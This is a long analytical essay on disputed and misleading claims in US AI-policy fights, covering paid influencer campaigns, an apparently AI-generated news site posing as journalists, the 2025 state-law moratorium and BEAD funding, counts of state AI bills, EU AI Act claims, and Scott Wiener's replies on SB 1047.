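Mast replied within a day or so. "My job is not to be a yes-man to David Sacks," he told Axios (2026), adding that the same went for Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. On X, he told Huang that "you and your paid minions" were fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies, and invited him to a debate. He wrote that the influencers had copied Nvidia's talking points so closely that "you all made the same spelling error", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

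Those replies went beyond the evidence. Only two accounts had made the error, and nobody had proved that Nvidia or anyone else had paid for the posts. Mast also devoted part of his answer to Nvidia's bathrooms and political donations.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's January 21 news release, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), was more useful because it compared the bill with Congress's long-standing review of arms sales. But Mast also oversimplified the bill there. He said it kept advanced chips out of the hands of "Chinese commie spies", although officials could still have approved sales to China after the temporary ban ended and Congress had 30 days to review them.

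The evidence for payment is that several of the accounts had apparently taken part in past campaigns run by Influenceable, a company that pays conservatives to post. Model Republic wrote that it did not know whether Influenceable, or anyone else, had organized the January posts, and that like-minded people might simply have shared talking points. Nvidia, which had lobbied for the right to sell to China, was the obvious beneficiary. It did not answer questions from Model Republic or the Daily Caller News Foundation about the posts. It told Axios that critics of the administration's policy were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors".

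Later accounts were less cautious, and people exposing the campaign exaggerated, as its participants had. Techdirt wrote in *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* that lobbying firms "appear to have leveraged" the influencers, and claimed that all the posts had the same language and typos.

In a later Model Republic article, *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Johnston described seven similar posts against a Florida bill on data centres, also made within 27 hours. He had since learned that one of the people who attacked the OVERWATCH Act had recruited for Influenceable, but wrote that this was still not a "smoking gun".

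On November 16, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* offered better evidence about a different company, Urban Legend. The reporter, Philip Dowdell, found more than 80 influencers whose posts about AI contained links that passed through a tracking address. Many of those links listed Urban Legend as the traffic source, and an old version of the company's software included terms for paying people by results. One of the promoted articles praised the sale of H200 chips to China. Urban Legend declined to comment. The links make it likely that someone paid for those posts, but they don't show that anyone paid for the attacks on Mast's bill in January.

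The January campaign did not stop the bill, which Mast's committee advanced six days after the first posts. In July, Senator Jim Banks put his version into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 4 congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence package.

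### Build American AI's offers to influencers

Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives. When it started, the super PAC's leaders promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation" of groups that wanted more regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

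In spring 2026, SM4, a marketing agency working for Build American AI, tried to recruit Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers. Lorenz reported the offer in WIRED. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, published long extracts from her article in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). Marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An SM4 employee told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important".

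In a sample script, the speaker worried that China might obtain "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs, and ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reported that an earlier phase of the campaign had used ordinary lifestyle videos that praised American AI, and that some creators had turned the work down.

This case is much better documented than the January posts. Lorenz received the offer herself, other creators confirmed getting similar ones, and she had Build American AI's written briefing for influencers. Two mothers who posted for the campaign did not say who was paying, but they labelled their videos as advertisements, so the Tech Oversight Project's description of "undisclosed influencer ads" is slightly misleading.

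The published script doesn't mention a bill, so it doesn't misrepresent one. Its warnings about China are predictions. But viewers did not know that the speaker's fears came from a group that wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

The dispute about funding concerns OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, which the company's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". In June it added that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity, and that the company did not direct the super PAC or have any view into its operations.

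Garrison Lovely, who had accused a16z of lying in 2024, collected these denials and the evidence against them in his newsletter, Obsolete. The most awkward item for OpenAI is a June text message to a reporter from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. According to Obsolete, Leamer referred to OpenAI itself as a funder. He may have been speaking loosely about Brockman's money, and OpenAI continued to deny being a funder. The evidence shows that OpenAI's leaders helped create and pay for the super PAC, but not that the company did. The Tech Oversight Project calls the network "OpenAI-funded" in its headline, although this is disputed.

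Obsolete also reported that Lorenz and Johnston had connected Build American AI to two accounts on X that appeared to be on opposite sides. One mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of them and shared a picture of an assault rifle. If the connection is real, the group was misrepresenting its opponents as well as hiding its own role.

### The Wire by Acutus

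In April 2026, a reporter named Michael Chen, who said he wrote for The Wire by Acutus, emailed Nathan Calvin for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Calvin had worked on SB 1047 and was by then general counsel of Encode, formerly Encode Justice. Chen gave the article's title in advance, framed the subject in loaded terms and offered only a written interview.

Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston found no sign that Chen existed. The site had published 94 articles in under four months without naming an editor or a reporter. A detection program classified 69 percent of them as entirely AI-written and another 28 percent as partly AI-written.

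Such programs can be wrong, but the site's code supported the result. It included a button for generating a draft, instructions for an "AI interviewer", and records of automated reviews. A typical review took 44 seconds from the first correction to the last. The site's software had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, but the operators published them anyway. A Harvard professor who answered the site's questions believed he was helping "independent journalists".

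Johnston's account of who paid for the site rests on several inferences. Patrick Hynes, who runs a public relations firm called Novus, posted or shared two of the four posts on X that linked to the site's articles. The articles often matched the interests of Novus's clients, which included Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. About 15 percent of the articles were about AI, and these criticized Anthropic and states that regulated the industry. Johnston concluded that Leading the Future "may be" using the site, but qualified this with "If I'm right".

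Leading the Future replied, "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article." It said an outside contractor seemed to have used the site, and that it had dismissed the contractor. The super PAC denied responsibility, but its statement confirms part of Johnston's theory, because someone working for the super PAC had used the site. The statement does not show that the super PAC ordered the articles or that OpenAI knew about them.

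Here too, the inference became more definite as others repeated it. Johnston's own headline said that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding" the site. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* described only a "link", but Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* said that "massive companies" had backed the site. It also conceded that OpenAI and Leading the Future might be telling the truth when they distanced themselves from the site.

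Nobody has identified a false statement about the Tennessee bill in the site's articles. The documented deception was about who was asking the questions. Plagiarism Today reported that the site had almost no traffic and stopped publishing after Johnston exposed it. Its operators may have hoped to reach people indirectly, though. They let other publishers reprint the articles for free and allowed AI companies' crawlers to read them, so a chatbot could have repeated the site's claims to people who had never heard of it.

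## Disputed descriptions of the federal moratorium and the EU AI Act

People who want less regulation of AI also complain that opponents misdescribe their proposals. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, spent June telling critics that they had misread his version, much as Wiener had done with SB 1047 a year earlier. American Innovators Network, which supported the idea, published a list of "myths" about it titled *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*. The list described a pause on "new or pending" state laws, but every version in Congress also covered laws already in force.

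### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The House passed its version on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems included software whose scores or recommendations materially influence human decisions. The ban would also have covered laws aimed at AI developers, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

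The proposed federal moratorium exempted laws that mainly helped people deploy AI, "generally applicable" laws that treated AI like other technology, and provisions that carried a criminal penalty. The House added the exception for criminal penalties before the vote, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

Some opponents ignored these exceptions. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, printed the whole clause in its *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), but said it would stop states from enforcing "any AI-related laws for a decade", which the clause itself contradicts. The Washington Examiner's news article *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* quoted a sentence that did not match the text the House had passed, apparently from an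 earlier version.

Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions out of such a bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy aim. On June 5, Cruz attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which was to give states $42.45 billion to build high-speed internet networks. His text, reprinted in Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to the program and blocked program money for states that did not comply.

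Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) reported that the committee had dropped the moratorium and instead made the $500 million conditional on a pause. But the June 5 text had a subsection headed "Moratorium", which barred states from enforcing AI laws whether or not they took any money. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed this out in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*. The headline therefore misrepresented the text, although the think tank noted that Senate Republicans' own materials had implied that the moratorium was optional. It also accused the drafters of trying to "disguise" a ban, but the wording cannot prove that they intended to.

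Date (2025) | Who had to stop enforcing AI laws | Exceptions
---|---|---
May 22, House | Every state, for 10 years | Laws that help AI deployment, generally applicable laws, criminal penalties
June 5, Cruz | Every state, read literally, for 10 years | No exception for criminal penalties
June 25, Cruz | States to which the program committed money after the bill became law, for 10 years | Much the same, with clearer wording on generally applicable laws
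June 27, Cruz | As on June 25, but a state that refused the new $500 million could not lose its existing money for enforcing AI laws | As on June 25
June 29, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn | As on June 27, for 5 years | Named child safety and artists' rights, with a limit on the burden a law could place on AI

### How much broadband money a state could lose

Cruz called the June 25 version a "temporary pause". A one-page summary from his Senate Commerce Committee, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, described it as "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states". According to the summary, a state would have to pause its AI laws "if - and only if" it chose to take some of the new $500 million.

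A reporter asked whether states that kept their AI laws could still get money from the original program. Cruz's office replied that the government had already committed all of that money, and that the Congressional Budget Office "has confirmed this applies only to the unobligated $500M", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025).

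Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, answered "Wrong" in a memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. She argued that the text had a "backdoor" to the whole $42.45 billion. Under the June 25 text, the agency running the program could withdraw "grant funds awarded" to a state that was not complying with the pause. Her example was Utah, which had been promised $317 million and already required businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with generative AI. Cantwell argued that Utah would have to certify its compliance even if it wanted none of the new money, and could not pay the companies building its networks until it had done so.

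Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in *The AI Moratorium* (2025) that the withdrawal clause "clearly and unambiguously" covered the old money as well as the new. A state that accepted a small share of the $500 million and then broke the pause, even by accident, could lose everything the program had promised it. Cruz's office claimed that only the new money was at stake, which is a misrepresentation, or at best a strained reading. In a memo from the same week, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold thought a court would probably agree with them but were not certain.

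Cantwell's claim about states that refused the new money was weaker. The pause bound only states to which the program committed money after the bill became law, and it had already committed the $42.45 billion. She replied that the states had not yet committed that money to builders, and that the funding clause mentioned those builders. Her reading is contested. Bullock and Arnold saw a narrower danger that the government could withdraw a state's money for another reason, such as wasteful spending, and then attach the pause when it offered the money again.

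Cruz could have avoided most of this dispute. Tech Policy Press' *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* pointed out that a cross-reference to the $500 million would have limited the condition to the new money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, then insisted that the text plainly exclude the $42 billion, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz eventually added the words his critics had said were missing, as Wiener had done with the shutdown clause.

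The June 27 text still did not do quite what the parliamentarian had asked. Bullock (2025) explained in *The AI moratorium*, a follow-up with nearly the same title, that a state could now safely refuse the new money, but a state that took it still risked all its funds. If the program had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, after setting aside the $25 million that Cruz reserved for negotiating contracts, Utah would have received about $3.5 million and put its $317 million at risk to get it. By June 30, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, Cruz's office was saying that existing funds were at risk only for states that accepted new ones, which was more accurate than the description it had given five days earlier.

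Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department ran the program, made Cruz's case harder to believe when he posted that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws" by creating "a single national standard for AI". The bill contained no national standard, so Lutnick, a supporter, had misrepresented it. In an article on the June 25 text, the Center for American Progress reasoned that a voluntary program could end the differences between states only if the department pressed every state to join. The Center was predicting what Lutnick would do, and his post was the best evidence for that prediction.

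### Whether child-safety laws would survive

Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation on June 28 that the provision "explicitly and unambiguously" excluded Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects musicians from unauthorized copies of their voices. He argued that the pause did not cover "any law of general applicability". He also considered a Texas law on child pornography safe. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, had written two days earlier that the provision still created "too much risk" for the ELVIS Act.

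The text in print that day did not name either law, so "explicitly" was wrong. It is harder to say whether the two laws were generally applicable. The ELVIS Act bans copying a voice by any technology, which suggests that it was. But Tennessee passed it because of AI, and AI companies would bear most of its effects. Bullock (2025) returned to the term in December, in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, and found no court decisions that did much to clarify what it would mean for AI. Cruz presented a contested reading of the ELVIS Act as certain.

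The earlier drafts were worse for child safety than either side seems to have noticed. The House text joined its conditions for an exception with "and". Read literally, it exempted a generally applicable law only if the law's main purpose was also to help AI deployment, which is not the purpose of any child-safety law. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, but Cruz's June 5 version repeated the problem. The Senate Commerce Committee's revised bill corrected it by using "or".

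The House text's exception for criminal penalties would have protected laws against child abuse images, but Cruz's versions left that exception out. Under his versions, a state that banned all such images, however they were made, could still have relied on the exception for generally applicable laws, but a state with a separate crime for AI-generated images would have had a much weaker claim to it.

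Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the moratorium, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It listed laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the protection of a person's voice as examples of generally applicable laws. But a law that dealt with AI was exempt only if it did so "without undue or disproportionate burden". In another commentary, *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the burden test probably applied to everything on the list, and that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would probably fail it. A law aimed at AI-made voices, for example, burdens AI more than other technology almost by design.

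Supporters disagreed. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* said the new wording clarified "what was already true", that the moratorium exempted generally applicable laws. That had been the natural reading since June 25, but the compromise did more than clarify, because it also added a burden test.

Cantwell wrote that the Blackburn-Cruz amendment "does nothing to protect kids or consumers" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*). If R Street was right that the exemption already existed, her criticism of the new list had some merit, but the amendment would still have helped states by halving the length of the pause. She also claimed that states, schools and parents would have to prove that a law placed no undue burden on a company. That reading is contested, because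 the clause she quoted did not assign the burden of proof, though courts often place it on whoever relies on an exception.

Her least convincing example was robocalls. She argued that the provision would override state laws on automatic telephone diallers, one from 1981, because diallers counted as AI. But a machine that works down a list of numbers does not obviously use AI, and the bill's definition of an automated decision system required machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI.

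### The vote and the executive order

Blackburn abandoned the compromise, citing "problems with the language", and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Cruz told senators that the deal had "protected kids" but that "outside interests" had opposed it. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that he also blamed China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader, among others. These remarks did not answer the objection that the burden test would defeat the exemption.

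In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that sought to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order concerned what was left of the original $42.45 billion after states had paid for their networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) reported that experts saw possible legal problems and that states were unsure whether to sue. The order matched the critics' prediction that the administration would use existing broadband funds to pressure states, though it doesn't show what Cruz's bill meant.

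### What "1,000 AI bills" counted

Supporters of the moratorium often said that states were considering more than 1,000 AI bills. The number helped them argue for a single national rule, as the super PAC Leading the Future later did. The Washington Examiner went further and referred to about 1,000 "regulatory AI bills enacted or pending".

In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found that roughly 40 percent of the bills did not really seem to be about AI. About 90 percent of the rest placed no specific requirements on AI developers, and some of those helped the industry. He added that roughly 80 percent of all state bills never become law. On these figures, about 60 of 1,000 bills would regulate developers, and about 12 of those would become law if they passed at the usual rate.

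Dean Ball, the SB 1047 critic who later worked at the White House, similarly concluded that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation (cited in Consumer Federation of America, 2025). The same source compared two trackers. Vanderbilt University's AI law lab included every bill that touched on AI, while the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed only bills that governed private organizations across all sectors.

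However, the narrow tracker misses some real regulation. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* acknowledged that it left out many sector-specific bills, while legislators were increasingly writing rules for chatbots, health systems and pricing software. Adler's figure for developers also understates how many laws the moratorium would have affected, because the ban also covered rules for businesses that used AI but didn't develop it.

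Counts of enacted laws vary just as widely:

- Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, in *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, counted nearly 900 AI bills from 2019 to 2024, of which 142 passed, or about one in six.
- Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counted 276 enacted bills, but included state budgets that paid for AI research.
- University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* found 113 bills that year on AI and consumer protection, 27 of them about housing. The states that passed the most had enacted ten between them.

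By 2026, the number of bills cited had grown. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* cited a tally of more than 1,500 bills under consideration and more than 100 existing laws in 40 states.

In 2025 it was fair to say that states were considering 1,000 bills that mentioned AI, but not that all of those bills would regulate it. Supporters of the moratorium could have made their case without the larger claim, because even a dozen laws on developers could create the conflicting rules they feared. A company that sells the same model everywhere may have to change it because of one strict law in California.

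### The claim that Europe would ban American open-source models

On May 11, 2023, two committees of the European Parliament adopted their version of the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. Two days later, the blog post *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023) said the amended Act "would ban" OpenAI, Amazon, Google and IBM from offering API access to generative models. (An API lets other companies' software use a model over the internet.) The post also said the Act would punish American open-source developers, and sites such as GitHub, if "unlicensed" generative models became available in Europe. Readers copied the post onto forums and social networks, often with the opening paragraph intact.

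The committees' text contradicts the claim about APIs. It provided for companies to offer models this way, and under its explanatory passages they were to cooperate with their customers for as long as they offered the service. The developer of a "foundation model", a large model that others can adapt to many uses, had to reduce its risks, document it and register it in an EU database, but did not need a licence or other approval from an authority first. These duties were the same for European and American companies.

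The post was more accurate about open source. The draft exempted many open-source AI components but expressly excluded foundation models from the exemption, so a volunteer group that released one would have had many of the same duties as Google. It was reasonable to predict that some developers would avoid Europe as a result, and critics who knew the text well had similar worries. On the day of the vote, Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) praised the draft's new safeguards but examined its effect on open source. GitHub, one of the supposed targets, recounted in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* that it had joined a coalition asking Parliament to improve the Act.

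The post also barely conveyed how far the text was from becoming law. Parliament still had to negotiate with the Commission and the member states. *The European Parliament's AI Regulation* (2023), a legal commentary, suggested that Parliament had deliberately asked for more than it expected to get, and warned readers not to treat Parliament's version as agreed.

Members of Parliament and the Commission do not appear to have answered the post publicly. They did respond within days when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that same spring that the company might have to leave Europe because of the Act. ITPro's *What's the EU's problem with open source?* described a "fierce response from lawmakers", after which Altman backed down. The post contained more specific errors than his warning, but it was anonymous and he was famous.

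The final Act, adopted in 2024, is more lenient toward open-source models than the committees' draft was. Their developers do not have to produce the technical documentation that other developers of general-purpose models must prepare for regulators and customers, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, whether or not the model is open. The developer does not need a licence to release it, but the Commission can later require the developer to withdraw it.

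## How Scott Wiener answered his critics and what became of his bills

European lawmakers seem to have ignored the blog post that accused them of banning American open-source models. Wiener, by contrast, responded to criticism of SB 1047 with public letters to the AI community, two investment firms and a member of Congress, and he kept amending the bill during that time. The Legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it. A year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill that Wiener had also written.

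### Wiener's replies in order

Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023, five months before he introduced it, to hear objections early. He also asked Y Combinator for comments that year. The outline was later a good answer to people who accused him of rushing, but it did not prevent the misreadings of 2024. The flurry of social media posts came only that spring, when the bill was already moving through the Senate.

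He responded to the posts on May 20 with *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). Above all, he wrote, he wanted readers to remember that he was eager to work with them on the bill. He offered meetings with his staff and promised a town hall in the coming weeks. He then listed things the bill did not do, including banning any model, requiring a licence, threatening anyone with prison for training or releasing a model, and letting private citizens sue. To show that the bill was already a compromise, he named three stricter ideas he had turned down: automatic liability for damage, a state licence before release, and a right for any member of the public to sue.

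This was the most candid of his letters. Wiener acknowledged that some people had raised fair concerns about the burden on small developers and academics, and he named the two definitions he was considering changing. The bill text printed 16 days later, on June 5, changed both.

By July 1 he was less patient. He addressed his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* to the two firms, but wrote that he had to correct the record for startup founders, who were probably the readers he cared about most. Three of the letter's four numbered headings begin with "False claim".

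The claims under those headings were of different kinds. The one about jail was a misrepresentation. The one about companies leaving California was a prediction, although Y Combinator had supported it with a misreading of the bill. Under the last heading, "Inaccurate claims about specific provisions", Wiener included complaints that the bill was vague and that its computing threshold was arbitrary. Those are value judgements, and he partly accepted both. He wrote that the language of any bill can be improved. He also said he understood the worry that 10^26 FLOP might be a poor guide to the risks of future models and, oddly for an objection he had listed as inaccurate, thanked Y Combinator for raising it.

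His August 11 *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* was gentler, since Lofgren was a fellow Democrat whose opinion other members of Congress might follow. He told her that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. She had complained that the bill ignored harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. Wiener listed nine other pending AI bills that dealt with those harms, and explained that California's Legislature usually considers bills one at a time, whereas Congress often combines them into packages. This was one of his best answers because it gave her an easily checked fact that she may not have known.

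The August letter also made AI sound more dangerous than the May letter had. In May, Wiener told developers that current models lacked the hazardous capabilities that worried him, that the next generation probably would too, and that frontier models might never have them. In August, he told Lofgren that advanced models were "rapidly approaching" a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons. New reports had appeared in between, and both statements can be true. But he was reassuring people who feared the cost of the bill and alarming someone who doubted the need for it, and anyone who read both letters could easily have noticed the change in emphasis.

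Wiener replied more briefly to OpenAI's letter of August 21. According to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024), he dismissed the warning about companies leaving as a "tired argument", for the same reason he had given Y Combinator. At a news conference five days later, he said the bill would not "in any way impede innovation", a prediction he made with as much certainty as his opponents had made theirs.

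The bill also had its own website, which carried all three letters and gave reporters and legislators one place to look for Wiener's side of the argument. But each letter was long and answered a particular set of critics. Someone who wanted to know whether the shutdown duty covered open-source models would have found three answers, the first about wording that Wiener had since replaced.

### Promises, experts and invitations

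Wiener often pointed out that the largest AI labs had already promised the White House, and later an international summit in Seoul, that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. He argued that a law requiring those tests could hardly ruin them. He added that companies might abandon voluntary commitments when their leaders changed or competition increased.

This is a good argument about testing, but critics objected more to two provisions the companies had not agreed to: paying a tenth of their computing costs for a violation, and taking legal responsibility for other people's modified copies. The argument also did not apply to open-source developers who had not promised to test their models.

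Wiener cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, who had endorsed the bill. Their support was a reason to take the risks seriously, but much weaker evidence about what a clause meant or what the bill would cost. Famous researchers also opposed the bill, and Goldman listed Li, Google Brain founder Andrew Ng, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, among them.

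Wiener invited amendments partly to get help with the drafting, but the invitations also put pressure on his critics. In July he pointed out that neither Y Combinator nor a16z had sent him a detailed proposal, which implied that they wanted to stop the bill rather than improve it. a16z's reply of August 2 still attacked the whole bill, but it pointed out the gap in the shutdown clause that Wiener closed that month.

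Some critics who accepted the invitation were disappointed. Ng told Goldman that Wiener "didn't say much" when they spoke, and that the amendments had not dealt with the technology industry's main concerns. Wiener described the process as fairly collaborative and praised some of the industry's lobbyists for engaging constructively. Both accounts may be accurate, because a lawmaker can listen carefully to someone who objects to regulating models at all and still have no amendment that would satisfy them.

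### The costs of a public rebuttal

Wiener had to repeat the claims about his bill to deny them in public. His July letter quoted Y Combinator's sentence about jail in full, under a heading that contained the words "SB 1047 will send model developers to jail". A founder who skimmed the letter might have remembered the claim but not the denial, and psychologists have tested how often that happens. Wiener's denial did help spread the claim, because news outlets that quoted him had to explain what he was denying.

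Wiener could have begun his letter with the rule that perjury requires a deliberate lie. He explains this, using a tax return as an example, but only after stating the accusation and his anger about it.

The angry tone of Wiener's letter also had a downside. He began by calling both firms respected and talented, then accused them of "highly inflammatory distortions", a "scare tactic" and an "irresponsible" claim. A few days later he told Goldman that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is", and compared the two sides to the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. His letter can't have eased that division, and a16z replied by attacking his own legal claims.

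Some of those claims were wrong or overconfident, including his statement about when the Attorney General could sue and his assurance that the shutdown clause was "crystal clear". A lawmaker who publishes a numbered list of other people's errors needs to make few himself, because opponents will use them to dismiss his correct points.

Wiener's letter was probably better than silence. Y Combinator had sent its claim about jail to the Legislature and to founders, and Wiener, as the bill's author, could refute it with as much authority as anyone. The letter also led a16z to concede a point about perjury. It would have been stronger if Wiener had rebutted only the claims that the bill's text plainly contradicted and treated the rest as disagreements.

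### Amendment as a reply

Wiener could also answer a charge by removing the words that had prompted it. Opponents could not then honestly quote those words as part of the bill, whereas they could dispute a letter for months.

Change (2024) | Charge it answered | What lay behind the charge
---|---|---
$100 million minimum, June 5 | The bill could cover startups | A real fault, since the performance test had no minimum cost
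Definition of reasonable assurance, June 5 | Developers must guarantee safety | Mostly a misreading, though the bill had not defined the phrase
End of the limited duty exemption, June 20 | Developers must judge a model before it exists | A real fault, which the Assembly committee also saw
Shutdown duty limited to models a developer controls, in stages from June 5 to August | A kill switch would end open-source AI | Unclear wording
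$10 million minimum for fine-tuning, August | Small companies that modify models could become developers | A real fault
Oath removed, August | Developers could go to jail for honest mistakes | A misreading
Reasonable care, August | Developers must guarantee safety | Mostly a misreading by then
Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, August | The state could seek penalties before anything had gone wrong | An accurate description of a policy that critics disliked

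When critics were right about a flaw in the bill, only an amendment could adequately answer them. The February text did not exempt startups, so a letter could not have rebutted that criticism.

The oath was different because critics had misdescribed it. Giving it up still seems a sensible trade, since Wiener lost little by it. But removing a clause can look like admitting that the critics were right about it, and can teach them that false claims win concessions.

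Wiener wrote in May that the duty in the shutdown clause ended once a model left its developer's possession. The clause then changed three times by the end of August. The final wording was much better, but each change made his earlier assurances less convincing. Frequent amendments also leave more outdated versions for people to quote.

The August amendments won over at least one important critic, Anthropic, which had objected to letting the Attorney General sue for negligence before any disaster had happened. Brice reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company still worried about broad enforcement and burdensome reporting. OpenAI came out against the bill six days after Wiener announced the amendments. Daniel Jeffries, the head of the startup Kentaurus AI, had told Goldman in July that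 he had read every version and that "the essence of the bill remains the same".

Some people who wanted strict regulation thought Wiener had conceded too much. The scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, told KQED's *California Blinks* that the bill had become "watered down" and that its value was mainly symbolic. A lawmaker who amends a bill to answer a false charge can therefore lose support among people who never believed the charge.

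### What Newsom's veto message adopted

If misrepresentations sank SB 1047, one might expect to find them in the governor's reasons. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, sided with Wiener on several points. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the arguments that there was no problem to solve and that the state had no role in solving it. His objections were these:

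- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
- It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
- It was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

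Newsom warned in general terms about curtailing innovation, but he did not mention prison, perjury, guarantees of safety, licences, the kill switch, open-source models or companies leaving California. In their August letter, reprinted in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, the trade groups had also complained that parts of the bill went further than the EU AI Act and that Wiener had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study. Newsom did not mention either complaint.

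His description of the bill was mostly fair. The bill did cover models based on their size rather than their use. The phrase about basic functions is a contested reading. The developer of a very large model would have had the same duties even if the model only suggested recipes, but those duties concerned only the risk of critical harm. His warning about a "false sense of security" is a prediction.

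Newsom's reasons resemble the critics' better arguments. Howard wanted the state to regulate systems in use, and Jeffries told Goldman that practical laws would deal with "use cases". Lofgren had asked for more evidence. Y Combinator had questioned whether computing power was the right measure of risk, one of the objections Wiener said in July he could understand.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener wrote that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". He also said he would have welcomed the governor's comments while he could still act on them. KQED reported his complaint that Newsom's office had not engaged with his own during the bill's passage. The complaint is plausible because Wiener had told Goldman in July that he was contacting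 the administration and would "love for the governor to provide feedback". If Newsom withheld his objections until the end, Wiener had no chance to answer them with a letter or an amendment.

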